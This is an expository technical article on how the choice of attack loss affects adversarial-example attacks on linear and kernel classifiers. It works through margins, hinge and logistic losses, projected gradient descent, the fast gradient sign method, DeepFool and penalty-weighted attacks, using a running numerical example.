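# Loss functions for adversarial examples against linear and kernel classifiers

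## Linear classifiers, margins and the attacker's problem

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or scanned images into digits. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong despite getting the original right. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, add the condition that the true class must stay the same. A picture of a panda repainted as a wombat is not an adversarial example if the classifier then answers "wombat".

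Attackers find adversarial examples by searching for an input that maximizes or minimizes some function. A function that only records whether the classifier is right or wrong is unsuitable, for reasons given below, so attackers use a smoother one, called the attack loss. Researchers have proposed many attack losses. The choice among them can determine whether an attack works at all, although against some classifiers they all lead to the same altered input. Linear and kernel classifiers are simple enough that one can often prove which case applies.

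The problem arose in spam filtering. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spammers who add innocent words to their messages, and computed which changes get an email past a naive Bayes filter with the least effort. Such a filter adds up the evidence word by word. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Their spammer could only send test messages and see how the filter classified them.

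### Score, boundary and margin

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. The classifier outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface (a hyperplane) when there are more.

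A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5 gives the input x = (3, 4) a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The correct label is +1 and the score is positive, so the classifier gets it right.

The signed margin m is the label times the score. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and here it is 20. Petersen and Zech, among others, use "margin" for the distance to the boundary instead. That distance is m divided by the length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the input lies 4 units from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, part of a machine learning course at Purdue University, derives the formula by projecting the input onto the boundary.

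Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the margin to 200, but every input keeps its label and the distance is still 4. Dividing the original w and b by 20 gives a margin of 1, again at distance 4. So an attacker can't infer the distance to the boundary from the margin alone. This matters because attack losses are mostly functions of the margin, and some of them behave very differently at 200 and at 1.

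### Why the error itself gives no direction

The attacker wants the classifier to make an error. The zero-one loss expresses this goal as a function that is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, count a tie between scores as an error, so an input on the boundary is already a success for the attacker.

Moving the input from (3, 4) to (2.9, 3.9) lowers the margin from 20 to 19.3. This is progress for the attacker, but the zero-one loss stays at 0 until the input reaches the boundary, where it jumps to 1. Its gradient, the list of slopes that a search uses to decide which way to move each feature, is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so a gradient search that starts at (3, 4) never moves. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as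 a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the same discontinuity obstructs training, and that people who train classifiers have long dealt with it by substituting a loss with nonzero slopes.

The substitutes that matter here are all functions of m. Three of them come from training:

- The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), trains support vector machines (SVMs).
- The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), trains logistic regression. It is the two-class case of cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.
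- The squared loss, (1 − m)², is the squared gap between score and label.

The reverse hinge loss, max(0, m), where m is the margin, is designed for attacks. Perdomo and Singer (2019) use it in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* because it reaches zero exactly when the classifier makes an error. The attacker minimises this loss, whereas they would have to maximise a training loss. Squaring it gives the variant max(0, m)².

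The table gives each function's value and, after the semicolon, its slope with respect to m.

| Function | m = 20 | m = 1 | m = 0 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; jump | 1; 0 |
| Hinge | 0; 0 | 0; kink (−1 to 0) | 1; −1 | 2; −1 |
| Logistic | 0.000000002; −0.000000002 | 0.31; −0.27 | 0.69; −0.50 | 1.31; −0.73 |
| Squared | 361; 38 | 0; 0 | 1; −2 | 4; −4 |
| Reverse hinge | 20; 1 | 1; 1 | 0; kink (0 to 1) | 0; 0 |
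| Squared reverse hinge | 400; 40 | 1; 2 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

For a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the input is this slope times the label times w. The gradient is therefore always parallel to w, and the loss affects only its length and whether it points in the same direction as w or the opposite one.

A loss with the wrong slope can ruin a gradient attack. At a margin of m = 20, the hinge loss is as flat as the zero-one loss, so gradient steps don't move the input. The logistic loss has a gradient in the right direction, but its slope is only about two billionths. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted this flattening, called saturation, in logistic regression once the model's predictions are confident enough. Saturation depends on the scale of the score. Dividing w and b by 20 leaves the input at the same distance from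 the boundary but reduces m to 1, where the logistic loss has a usable slope of −0.27. The squared loss grows with the margin at m = 20, so an attacker who maximised it would push the input deeper into the correct side. The reverse hinge loss has a slope of 1 up to the boundary and zero past it, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to cross.

### Three ways to state the problem

A large enough change to the input will fool almost any classifier, so the attacker's problem has to include the size of the change. Write v for the change (the perturbation) and ‖v‖ for its size. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, sets out the three usual forms, which for two classes come to this:

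- Most loss within a budget: make m(x + v) as low as possible, or a loss of it as high as possible, over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.
- Smallest change that crosses: make ‖v‖ as small as possible, subject to m(x + v) ≤ 0.
- Weighted sum: make ‖v‖ + c · penalty(m(x + v)) as small as possible, with no constraint. The penalty weight c sets how much the attacker cares about crossing relative to keeping the change small.

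With a fixed budget ε, an attack either succeeds or fails on each input, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. In the example, a Euclidean budget of 3 is too small for any attack loss to succeed, because every point within 3 units of the input lies on the correct side of the boundary. The smallest-change form instead gives the distance to the boundary, which is 4 here. Its solution lies exactly on the boundary, so in practice the attacker adds a tiny extra step to cross it. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer solves this second kind of problem, but minimizes the cost of editing the email instead of distance.

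According to Chan, the three forms give the same optimum once their constants are matched. However, Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, gives a counterexample in which the penalty is the raw score and the size of v is the sum of the absolute changes. In the running example, lowering the second feature by one unit adds 1 to the size and takes 4c off the penalty term. If c is above 1/4, each further unit lowers their sum, so there is no minimum. Cutting the penalty off at zero, which turns it into the reverse hinge loss, fixes this. Carlini and Wagner's attack on neural networks uses this form.

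The size of v depends on the norm used to measure it. Moving the example input to its nearest boundary point changes the features by −2.4 and −3.2. This change has a Euclidean norm (ℓ2) of 4, an ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) of 5.6, a max norm (ℓ∞, the largest absolute change) of 3.2, and an ℓ0 count (the number of features changed) of 2. The sensible choice depends on the application. Goodfellow and colleagues argue for the max norm on images, because a picture stored with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the range. Lowd and Meek use a sum of absolute changes weighted by feature, since deleting the product's name from an advertisement hurts the spammer more than deleting most other words.

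### Projected gradient descent

The standard tool for the budget form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step along the gradient of the attack loss and, if the step leaves the allowed set, returns to the nearest point inside it. For max-norm budgets, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the step moves every feature with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) applies this update to a logistic regression that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and shows altered digits that look almost unchanged but are misclassified.

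On the running example, with a max-norm budget of 3, a step size of 1 and the reverse hinge loss, PGD moves the input from (3, 4) to (2, 3), then (1, 2), then (0, 1). The margin falls from 20 to 13, 6 and −1, where the loss is zero and the search stops. With the logistic loss, the next step would lead to (−1, 0), which is outside the budget, and PGD would project it back to (0, 1). Mądry and colleagues restart PGD from many random points because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks. One run is enough for a linear classifier because its margin has no local peaks.

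### Training losses and attack penalties

An attacker with access to the classifier's training loss can reuse it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss, whereas training keeps the data fixed and changes the weights to reduce it. Mądry and colleagues combine the two in a single problem, with the attack as an inner maximisation and training as an outer minimisation. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) takes a similar approach with the hinge loss, which its attacker maximises within a norm budget.

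Robey and colleagues object to reusing training losses for attacks. Training losses work because they are upper bounds on the zero-one loss, so lowering the bound far enough also lowers the error. The hinge loss is already an upper bound, but the logistic loss must first be divided by log 2 because it is only 0.69 at the boundary. Raising an upper bound, however, does not guarantee an error. An attacker who moves an input from m = 0.9 to m = 0.1 raises the hinge loss from 0.1 to 0.9 without causing one. They conclude that the attacker should maximise the negative margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class and is positive exactly when that wrong class scores higher.

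This objection matters less for a two-class linear classifier than the argument suggests. The logistic loss falls steadily as the margin m rises, so the input with the highest loss also has the lowest margin, and an exact maximiser will find an error if the budget allows one. The attack can fail only if saturation stops the search from finding that maximum. The objection is more serious with three classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a three-class linear classifier for which even the input that exactly maximises cross-entropy is classified correctly, although an adversarial example lies within the budget.

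Using a loss to compare classifiers raises a separate problem. Le and colleagues proved that ranking classifiers by their worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss is the zero-one loss, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label. Any loss with a useful slope on correctly classified inputs therefore ranks some classifiers differently from robust accuracy. Suppose that under the worst attack one classifier keeps a margin of 0.1 on every input, so it makes no errors and has an average logistic loss of 0.64. Another has a margin of 10 on 40% of inputs and −0.1 on the rest, so it is wrong 60% of the time but has a lower average loss of 0.45. The theorem applies only to rankings, so such a loss can still be a good guide for attacking a given classifier.

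### Kernel classifiers

A kernel classifier scores an input x by computing its similarity k(xᵢ, x) to stored training points xᵢ, then taking a weighted sum of these similarities and adding a constant. If the similarity is the dot product xᵢ·x, the score reduces to w·x + b and the classifier is linear, which is why Lowd and Meek count SVMs with linear kernels among the linear filters. The common alternative is the Gaussian or RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With this kernel, the boundary can curve around groups of training points, so dividing the margin by the length of w no longer gives the distance to the boundary.

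For a linear classifier, the score has the same gradient, w, everywhere, but with a Gaussian kernel the gradient depends on the input and almost vanishes far from every training point. With γ = 1, an input 5 units from a training point has a similarity to it of about 10⁻¹¹. The attacker's gradient is the slope of the loss times the gradient of the score, so a steeper loss can make up for a saturated one but cannot restore a usable direction when the score's gradient has almost vanished. Goodfellow and colleagues described RBF networks, which are closely related to these classifiers, as more resistant to adversarial examples than more linear models. If a gradient attack on such a model fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the gradient may have been too small to lead to one.

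## A fixed budget against one linear classifier: when the loss makes no difference

For an attacker with a fixed budget, a formula gives the best perturbation against a two-class linear classifier, so no search is needed. The formula is the same for every attack loss that strictly falls as the margin rises, such as the logistic loss or the negative margin. The hinge and squared losses do not meet this condition. General attack software follows gradients instead of using the formula, and gradients can fail even when the formula would succeed.

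### The worst perturbation

Adding a perturbation v to an input with label y and margin m changes the score by w·v, so the new margin is m + y(w·v).

The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the most that w·v can reach over all perturbations of size one. A perturbation of size ε can reach ε times as much, and reversing it flips the sign. So y(w·v) never falls below −ε‖w‖*, and at least one perturbation within the budget reaches that value. The lowest margin the attacker can achieve is

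m − ε‖w‖*.

Suppose the attacker instead maximises h(m), where h is any strictly decreasing function of the margin m. A lower margin always gives a higher h(m), so the perturbations that maximise h(m) are exactly the ones that minimise the margin.

This second step works for any two-class classifier that decides by the sign of one score, including kernel classifiers, and for any set of allowed changes, whether or not a norm defines it. Linearity adds the formula for the lowest margin and ensures that the score has no local peaks or valleys where a search could get stuck.

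*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses the same relation to measure robustness. No perturbation smaller than m/‖w‖* can change the classifier's answer. The textbook describes this radius as a normalized margin. Unlike the margin m, the radius doesn't depend on the scale of w and b.

### Euclidean and maximum norms

For a Euclidean budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·v ≥ −‖w‖‖v‖, with equality only if v points directly away from w. The dual norm of w is then its ordinary length, and the worst perturbation is −yε w/‖w‖.

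In the running example, w = (3, 4) has length 5 and the input (3, 4) has a margin of 20. With a budget of 5, the worst perturbation is (−3, −4), which moves the input to (0, 0). The score there is the constant b = −5, so the margin is −5, which matches the formula's 20 − 5 · 5.

A max-norm budget lets every feature change by up to ε, independently of the others. Changing feature i by vᵢ adds wᵢvᵢ to the score. For an input labelled +1, the attacker lowers the score most by moving each feature a full ε against the sign of its weight, which adds −ε|wᵢ|. Summing over the features gives −ε‖w‖₁, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, derives the same result and remarks that sparse models, meaning those with few non-zero weights, are robust in linear prediction. That holds only if the remaining weights don't grow to compensate, because the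 change in score depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

In the example, the sum is 7, and the input reaches the boundary at ε = 20/7, or about 2.86. The table also includes the ℓ1 norm, whose dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Lowest margin | Boundary reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | −ε(0.6, 0.8) | 20 − 5ε | ε = 4 |
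| Maximum | 7 | −ε(1, 1) | 20 − 7ε | ε ≈ 2.86 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | −ε(0, 1) | 20 − 4ε | ε = 5 |

So the norm changes the best perturbation even though the loss does not. With a max-norm budget of 3, a Euclidean step of length 3 straight towards the boundary reduces the margin only to 5, while moving both features by 3 reduces it to −1.

The worst perturbation is unique for a Euclidean budget. For a max-norm budget, any feature with zero weight can change within the budget without affecting the score, and for an ℓ1 budget, two weights may tie for the largest magnitude. In these cases, two attack losses can produce different altered inputs with the same margin.

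Substituting m − ε‖w‖* for m in a decreasing loss gives the worst-case loss, which for the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖*)). Researchers use such formulas to train robust linear classifiers without running an attack at every step. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) builds its theory on the max-norm version, and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies the general version to the last layer of a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues published the max-norm formula in 2014, but they mistakenly multiplied the ε term by the label, so for inputs labelled −1 their formula gives the loss under a perturbation that lowers it instead of raising it.

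### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, attacks a classifier in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies by ε:

v = ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

Chan (2020) explains the method as the solution of a simplified problem, in which the attacker replaces the loss with its linear approximation around the original input and maximises that within a max-norm budget. For the reason given above, the attacker maximises a linear function by moving every feature as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the function. On a neural network the result is only approximate, because the loss curves away from its linear approximation.

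The method is exact on a linear classifier. The gradient is the slope of the loss times y · w. If the slope is negative, the gradient has the same signs as −y · w, so the step is the worst perturbation in the table, regardless of the slope's size.

The linear approximation can be very inaccurate and still lead the attacker to the most damaging perturbation. For example, at a margin of 20 with ε = 3, it predicts that the logistic loss will rise to about 0.00000005, but the loss actually rises to 1.31.

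In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) conclude that the stronger attacks developed for deep learning do no better than the fast gradient sign method in the linear case. In the running example, PGD took three steps of size 1 to reach (0, 1), while the fast gradient sign method takes one step of size 3.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The 99% is the true worst case for that budget, so no other attack loss could have raised it. For a neural network, the same figure would only be a lower bound, since a better attack might find more errors.

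The effect is so large because each image has 784 pixels. If every weight had the same size a, the sign step would shift the score by 0.25 · 784 · a = 196a. Randomly adding 0.25 to or subtracting it from each pixel would typically shift the score by only 7a, because most of the changes cancel out. Under a fixed max-norm budget, the attacker's effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels.

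The perturbation is the sign pattern of the weights, added for one class and subtracted for the other. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a human would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. This mismatch matters because an adversarial example must keep its true class. If a linear classifier's boundary coincided with the true one, any input that crossed it would have changed its true class, so it would not meet Petersen and Zech's conditions for an adversarial example.

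### Losses that are not strictly decreasing

Ribeiro and colleagues also give a result for losses that rise again. Within the budget, the score can take any value between s − ε‖w‖* and s + ε‖w‖*, where s is the original score. A convex loss, one that never curves downwards, is highest at one end of this range, so the attacker only has to compare the loss at the two ends.

Maximising the squared loss, (1 − m)², raises the margin instead of lowering it whenever the original margin is above 1. In the example, with a max-norm budget of 3, the margin can range from −1 to 41. The squared loss is 4 at the lower end and 1,600 at the upper end, so an exact maximiser makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. A larger budget doesn't help, because the upper end is always further from 1 than the lower end. When the original margin is below 1, maximising the loss lowers the margin, as intended,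 and when it is exactly 1, the loss is the same at both ends.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), never increases as the margin m grows, but it stays at zero once m reaches 1. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* states a theorem that, for any norm, the optimal perturbation for the hinge loss is the same as for the logistic loss. Whether this is right depends on the lowest margin within the budget, m − ε‖w‖*.

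- If it is below 1, the hinge loss is positive at the worst perturbation and strictly decreasing there, so only the perturbations with the lowest margin maximise it. The theorem is right, and there are no other optima.
- If it is 1 or more, the hinge loss is zero for every perturbation within the budget. The theorem's perturbation is still optimal, but so is any other, including no change at all.

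In the example, the hinge loss is zero throughout the Euclidean ball for every budget up to 3.8. The paper's proof notes that such inputs do not affect the objective, but the theorem refers to "the optimal solution" without qualification.

The tie in the hinge loss does not hurt an exact attacker, because it arises only when every margin within the budget is at least 1, and then no adversarial example exists. Once the budget reaches the decision boundary, the lowest margin is zero or less, and the same perturbations maximize both the hinge loss and the logistic loss.

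An attacker who uses gradient ascent does worse. With a Euclidean budget of 5, the hinge loss reaches its maximum of 6 at (0, 0), where the classifier is wrong, but gradient ascent never gets there because the gradient is zero at the original input.

Ribeiro and colleagues overlook this case in a proposition about the fast gradient sign method. They claim that the sign step attains the maximum for every convex loss that never increases with the margin. In the proof, they note that the slope is zero or negative but then treat it as negative. If the slope is exactly zero, the sign of the gradient is zero and the step leaves the input unchanged. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², which they list as an alternative to the logistic loss, is a counterexample. With a max-norm budget of 3, its maximum in the running example is 4, but the sign step leaves it at 0. The proposition is true if the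 loss is required to be strictly decreasing, because a strictly decreasing convex function has a negative slope everywhere. The paper's classification algorithms focus on the logistic loss, which meets this requirement.

The reverse hinge loss, which the attacker minimises, is flat only past the boundary. If the budget is too small to reach the boundary, this loss has the same optima as the strictly decreasing losses. If the budget reaches further, all points on or past the boundary have the same loss, so the attack may stop at a margin of 0 even when it could have reached, say, −5. Both margins count as errors, so the choice of loss doesn't affect robust accuracy.

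### Tiny gradients and zero gradients

The logistic loss is strictly decreasing in the margin, so in exact arithmetic its gradient always points in a direction that lowers the margin. But at a margin of 20 the gradient is so small that a plain gradient step of size 1 lowers the margin by only 0.00000005, and the attack needs about 19 million such steps to reach the boundary.

In single precision, the default number format in most neural network software, it never gets there. The first step should lower the first feature from 3 to 2.999999994, but neighbouring numbers around 3 are about 0.0000002 apart in this format, so the result rounds back to 3.

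The slope can also round to zero before the attacker takes a step. One way to compute it is to subtract 1 from the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. When the margin m is above about 17, single precision rounds that probability to exactly 1, so the subtraction gives 0. Computing the slope as −1/(1 + exp(m)) avoids the problem at a margin of 20, because single precision can store very small numbers. But if w and b are ten times larger, the margin is 200 and the slope is about −10⁻⁸⁷, which is too close to zero for single precision under any formula. Attacks on neural networks run into the same kind of rounding.

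A common remedy is to ignore the gradient's length. A normalised step divides the gradient by its length and multiplies by the step size, so the input always moves the same distance. In AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial from a community of security and machine learning practitioners, normalising made the attack succeed far more often than the raw gradient step did. The sign step also discards the length.

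Neither remedy can recover a direction from a gradient of exactly zero. The table shows the margin after one step from the original input. The raw step has size 1, the normalised step uses a Euclidean budget of 5, and the sign step uses a max-norm budget of 3.

| Attack loss | Slope at m = 20 | Raw step | Normalised step | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse hinge | 1 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Logistic, exact arithmetic | −2 × 10⁻⁹ | 19.99999995 | −5 | −1 |
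| Logistic, slope rounded to zero | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hinge | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

To avoid dividing by zero, the library function that normalises the gradient in AI Village's code divides by the gradient's length or by 10⁻¹², whichever is larger. In the running example, the logistic gradient is shorter than 10⁻¹² at margins above about 29, so the step is too short. At a margin of 40, it covers only about a fifty-thousandth of the intended distance. The sign step has no such threshold and works until the gradient rounds to zero.

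An attack using the hinge loss can sometimes succeed if it starts from a random point. A random point in the Euclidean ball of radius 5 has a 7% chance of having a margin below 1, where the hinge loss has a nonzero slope. For the max-norm budget of 3, the chance is 1 in 216. With hundreds of features, it is usually far smaller because the effects of random changes on the margin mostly cancel out.

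Changing the loss is more reliable. The negative margin has a slope of −1 everywhere and the same worst-case perturbation as the logistic loss, so the attacker can switch to it without weakening the attack. Dividing the score by a large enough constant before computing the logistic loss also removes the saturation without changing the worst-case perturbation.

With sign steps, PGD from the same starting point and with the same step size follows the same path for every strictly decreasing loss that has a usable slope, because the gradients of these losses differ only in length. For example, the logistic loss and the negative margin produce exactly the same points until rounding error changes a step. This holds for every two-class classifier with a single score, including those with curved boundaries. If two such attacks on a kernel classifier give different results, the cause must be a zero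 gradient, rounding, a different stopping rule, or a step that depends on the gradient's length.

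## The smallest change that crosses the boundary: how the penalty decides where the input stops

An attacker without a fixed budget usually looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. For a two-class linear classifier, a formula gives this change without using an attack loss. Attack software that also has to handle curved classifiers often minimises the weighted sum instead, so where the input stops depends on the penalty. At the same large penalty weight c, the reverse hinge loss leaves the input exactly on the boundary, the raw score sends it far past, and a squared penalty leaves it slightly short.

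### The formula

Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, derive the formula for linear SVMs. If s = w·x + b is the score of the original input, the smallest Euclidean change that brings it to the boundary is

v = −(s/‖w‖²) w.

The proof is geometric. To flip a positive decision, the change v must lower the score by at least s, so w·v ≤ −s. The changes that satisfy this fill a half-space, and the smallest is the point nearest the origin. That point lies in the direction −w, at a distance of s/‖w‖. In the running example, the formula gives −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4.

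The theorem assumes that the classifier is an SVM, but the proof uses only w and b, so the formula holds for logistic regression and every other two-class linear classifier. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already stated it in this general form. The training loss affects the attack only through the weights it produces.

Both papers count any change in the classifier's answer as a success. So if the classifier already gets x wrong, the formula moves x to the correct side, whereas an attacker would leave x unchanged.

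For other norms, the smallest size is m/‖w‖*, the budget at which the fixed-budget attack first reaches the boundary.

### The extra push

The formula's solution lies exactly on the boundary, where rounding can put the computed score on either side, so attackers go slightly further. Su and colleagues add a small ε to the size of the score in the formula, which gives every input a margin of −ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the whole change by 1.02, which in the example gives a change of length 4.08 and a margin of −0.4.

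Only the ε correction depends on the scale of the score. If we multiply w and b by 10, the factor 1.02 still gives a length of 4.08, but the same ε pushes the input only a tenth as far past the boundary.

Images create another difficulty, because a stored pixel can take only 256 values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, optimize over continuous pixel values and then round, which can undo an attack that has barely crossed the boundary. When this happens, they search for a working attack by changing one pixel value at a time, and they report that this search never failed.

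### DeepFool

DeepFool extends the formula to classifiers with a curved score f. At the current point, the attacker replaces f with its linear approximation, applies the formula to that, moves, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. Each step is

−(f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²) ∇f(x),

where ∇f is the gradient of the score. On a linear classifier, a single step lands on the boundary. For two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the procedure with Newton's method for finding a zero of a function.

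On a classifier with one feature and the score x² − 4, DeepFool starting at x = 6 moves to 3.33, then 2.27, then 2.02, and keeps approaching the boundary at 2 without crossing it. The extra 2% lengthens the total change from −4 to −4.08, so the input ends at 1.92, where the score is negative. DeepFool is greedy, so it may miss the smallest change on a curved classifier.

DeepFool has no attack loss to choose, but its steps depend on the function the attacker gives it. Suppose that function is the probability of the true class minus ½, which is zero at the same boundary as the score. At a margin of 20, its value is about 0.5, but its gradient is only about 10⁻⁸. DeepFool divides the value by the gradient, so its first step is almost 50 million units long when the boundary is 4 units away. This overshoot comes from saturation, which a small step size can hide in ordinary gradient descent.

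DeepFool fooled a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits with an average change of 0.20 times the length of the image vector, taking 0.11 seconds per image. An earlier method that solves a series of weighted problems averaged 0.25 and took over 4 seconds per image. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method, which averaged 1.0, is unfair because that method is built for the max norm, while the changes were measured in the Euclidean norm. The experiment also gave every image the same ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images got a larger change than they needed.

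### The weighted problem in one dimension

The weighted form used here is

½‖v‖² + c · penalty(m(x + v)).

For a linear classifier, only movement along w changes the margin. Sideways movement adds to the size and gains nothing, so the best v always points along −w for an input labelled +1. This leaves one unknown, the distance t that the input moves. In the running example the margin after moving is 20 − 5t, and the attacker minimises

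½t² + c · penalty(20 − 5t).

Moving the input slightly further increases the first term at rate t and reduces the second at 5c times the slope of the penalty. The input stops where the two rates are equal, or at a kink in the penalty.

- With the reverse hinge loss, max(0, m), the slope is 1 up to the boundary and 0 after it. The input moves t = 5c until c = 0.8. For every larger c it stops exactly at the boundary, t = 4.
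- With the raw score, which here is m without the cut-off at zero, the slope is always 1, so t = 5c without limit. This is the solution −cw in Chan's lectures.
- With the logistic penalty, log(1 + exp(m)), the slope is close to 1 far from the boundary, ½ on it, and close to 0 well past it. The input reaches the boundary at c = 1.6 and then slowly overshoots.
- With the squared penalty ½m², the slope is m itself, so t = 100c/(1 + 25c). This approaches 4 but never reaches it.

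The last column of the table is for the squared penalty with its target moved to a margin of −1, so the penalty becomes ½(m + 1)². All entries are values of t, and the boundary is at t = 4.

| c | Reverse hinge | Raw score | Logistic | Squared, target 0 | Squared, target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 4.00 |
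| 1.6 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 50.00 | 4.46 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 500.00 | 4.92 | 3.998 | 4.20 |

The reverse hinge loss is an exact penalty, meaning that a large enough finite weight c gives the same solution as the hard constraint. Here c must be at least m/‖w‖² = 20/25 = 0.8. The same number multiplies w in the formula for the smallest change. It is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which ½‖v‖² rises as the required drop in the score grows. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives the smallest change by solving for this multiplier.

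A squared penalty with its target on the boundary cannot be exact, because its slope shrinks to zero as the input approaches the boundary. However large c is, the last bit of movement would add more to the distance term than it would take off the weighted penalty, so the input stops short of the boundary.

### Searching for c

If the attacker tunes c separately for each input, the reverse hinge loss, the raw score and the logistic penalty all give the same smallest change, though at different values of c. Their results differ when c is wrong. At twice the value each needs to reach the boundary, the reverse hinge loss still gives t = 4, the logistic penalty gives 4.21 and the raw score gives 8.

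When many inputs share one c, the raw score moves every input by c‖w‖ regardless of its margin, so the weighted form is equivalent to a Euclidean budget of c‖w‖. With the reverse hinge loss, c‖w‖ is only an upper limit. For example, if ‖w‖ = 5 and c = 1, every input within 5 units of the boundary stops on it, and the rest move 5 units without reaching it.

Replacing ½‖v‖² with the length ‖v‖ makes the search even easier. Each unit of movement toward the boundary then adds 1 to the penalty and lowers the reverse hinge loss by 5. The input stays where it is when c is below 1/5 and moves all the way to the boundary when c is above 1/5. This threshold is 1/‖w‖, so it is the same for all inputs, whatever their distance from the boundary. If the raw score is used as the loss instead, the problem has no solution above the threshold, as in Chan's ℓ1 counterexample.

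So in theory an attacker using the reverse hinge loss could choose a huge c and skip the search for c, but a larger c makes gradient descent overshoot the boundary further. With a step size of 0.1 and the squared form, each step before the boundary adds 0.1(5c − t) to t, and each step beyond it subtracts 0.1t. Near the boundary, t then oscillates between about 3.6 and 4.1 if c = 1, but between 3.6 and 8.6 if c = 10. An attacker can keep the closest success found, but a large c makes the search for it coarser.

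Carlini and Wagner saw a similar tradeoff on a neural network that reads digits, using the many-class version of the reverse hinge loss, one of seven functions they compared. They tried values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They settled on using binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best one found over all values of c, and in 98% it was within 30%. A full search tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

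### Raising the loss of the true class

The logistic penalty in the table is the logistic loss for the wrong label, which the attacker minimises. An attacker could instead subtract c times the logistic loss for the true label, log(1 + exp(−m)). The two choices have the same optimum under a fixed budget, but they behave very differently in the weighted form.

The loss for the true label is nearly flat at a margin of 20 and becomes steep only past the boundary, so moving the input raises the loss fastest after the attack has succeeded. In the running example, the best t is almost zero for any c below 1.6. Just above 1.6 it jumps to 8, twice the distance needed, so no value of c makes the input stop near the boundary.

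Gradient descent does even worse because the objective now has two local minima. Starting from the original input and taking small steps, it settles at the first, where t is below 0.2. This minimum disappears only when c exceeds about 7 million, and by then the other is about 36 million units away. The table's penalties avoid this problem because they are all convex in v for a linear classifier, so every local minimum of the weighted sum is also a global minimum.

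### Asking for confidence

Sometimes the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong, for instance so the altered input also fools a different classifier. Carlini and Wagner allow for this by lowering the penalty's cutoff. With two classes, the penalty becomes max(m, −κ), where κ is the required confidence, and the input stops at a margin of −κ instead of 0.

With κ = 5, the running example stops at t = 5 whenever c is at least 1. In general, c has to be at least (m + κ)/‖w‖², so more confidence requires both a larger change and a larger c. κ is measured in the same units as the score, so if w and b are ten times larger, κ = 5 takes the input only 0.1 units past the boundary instead of 1.

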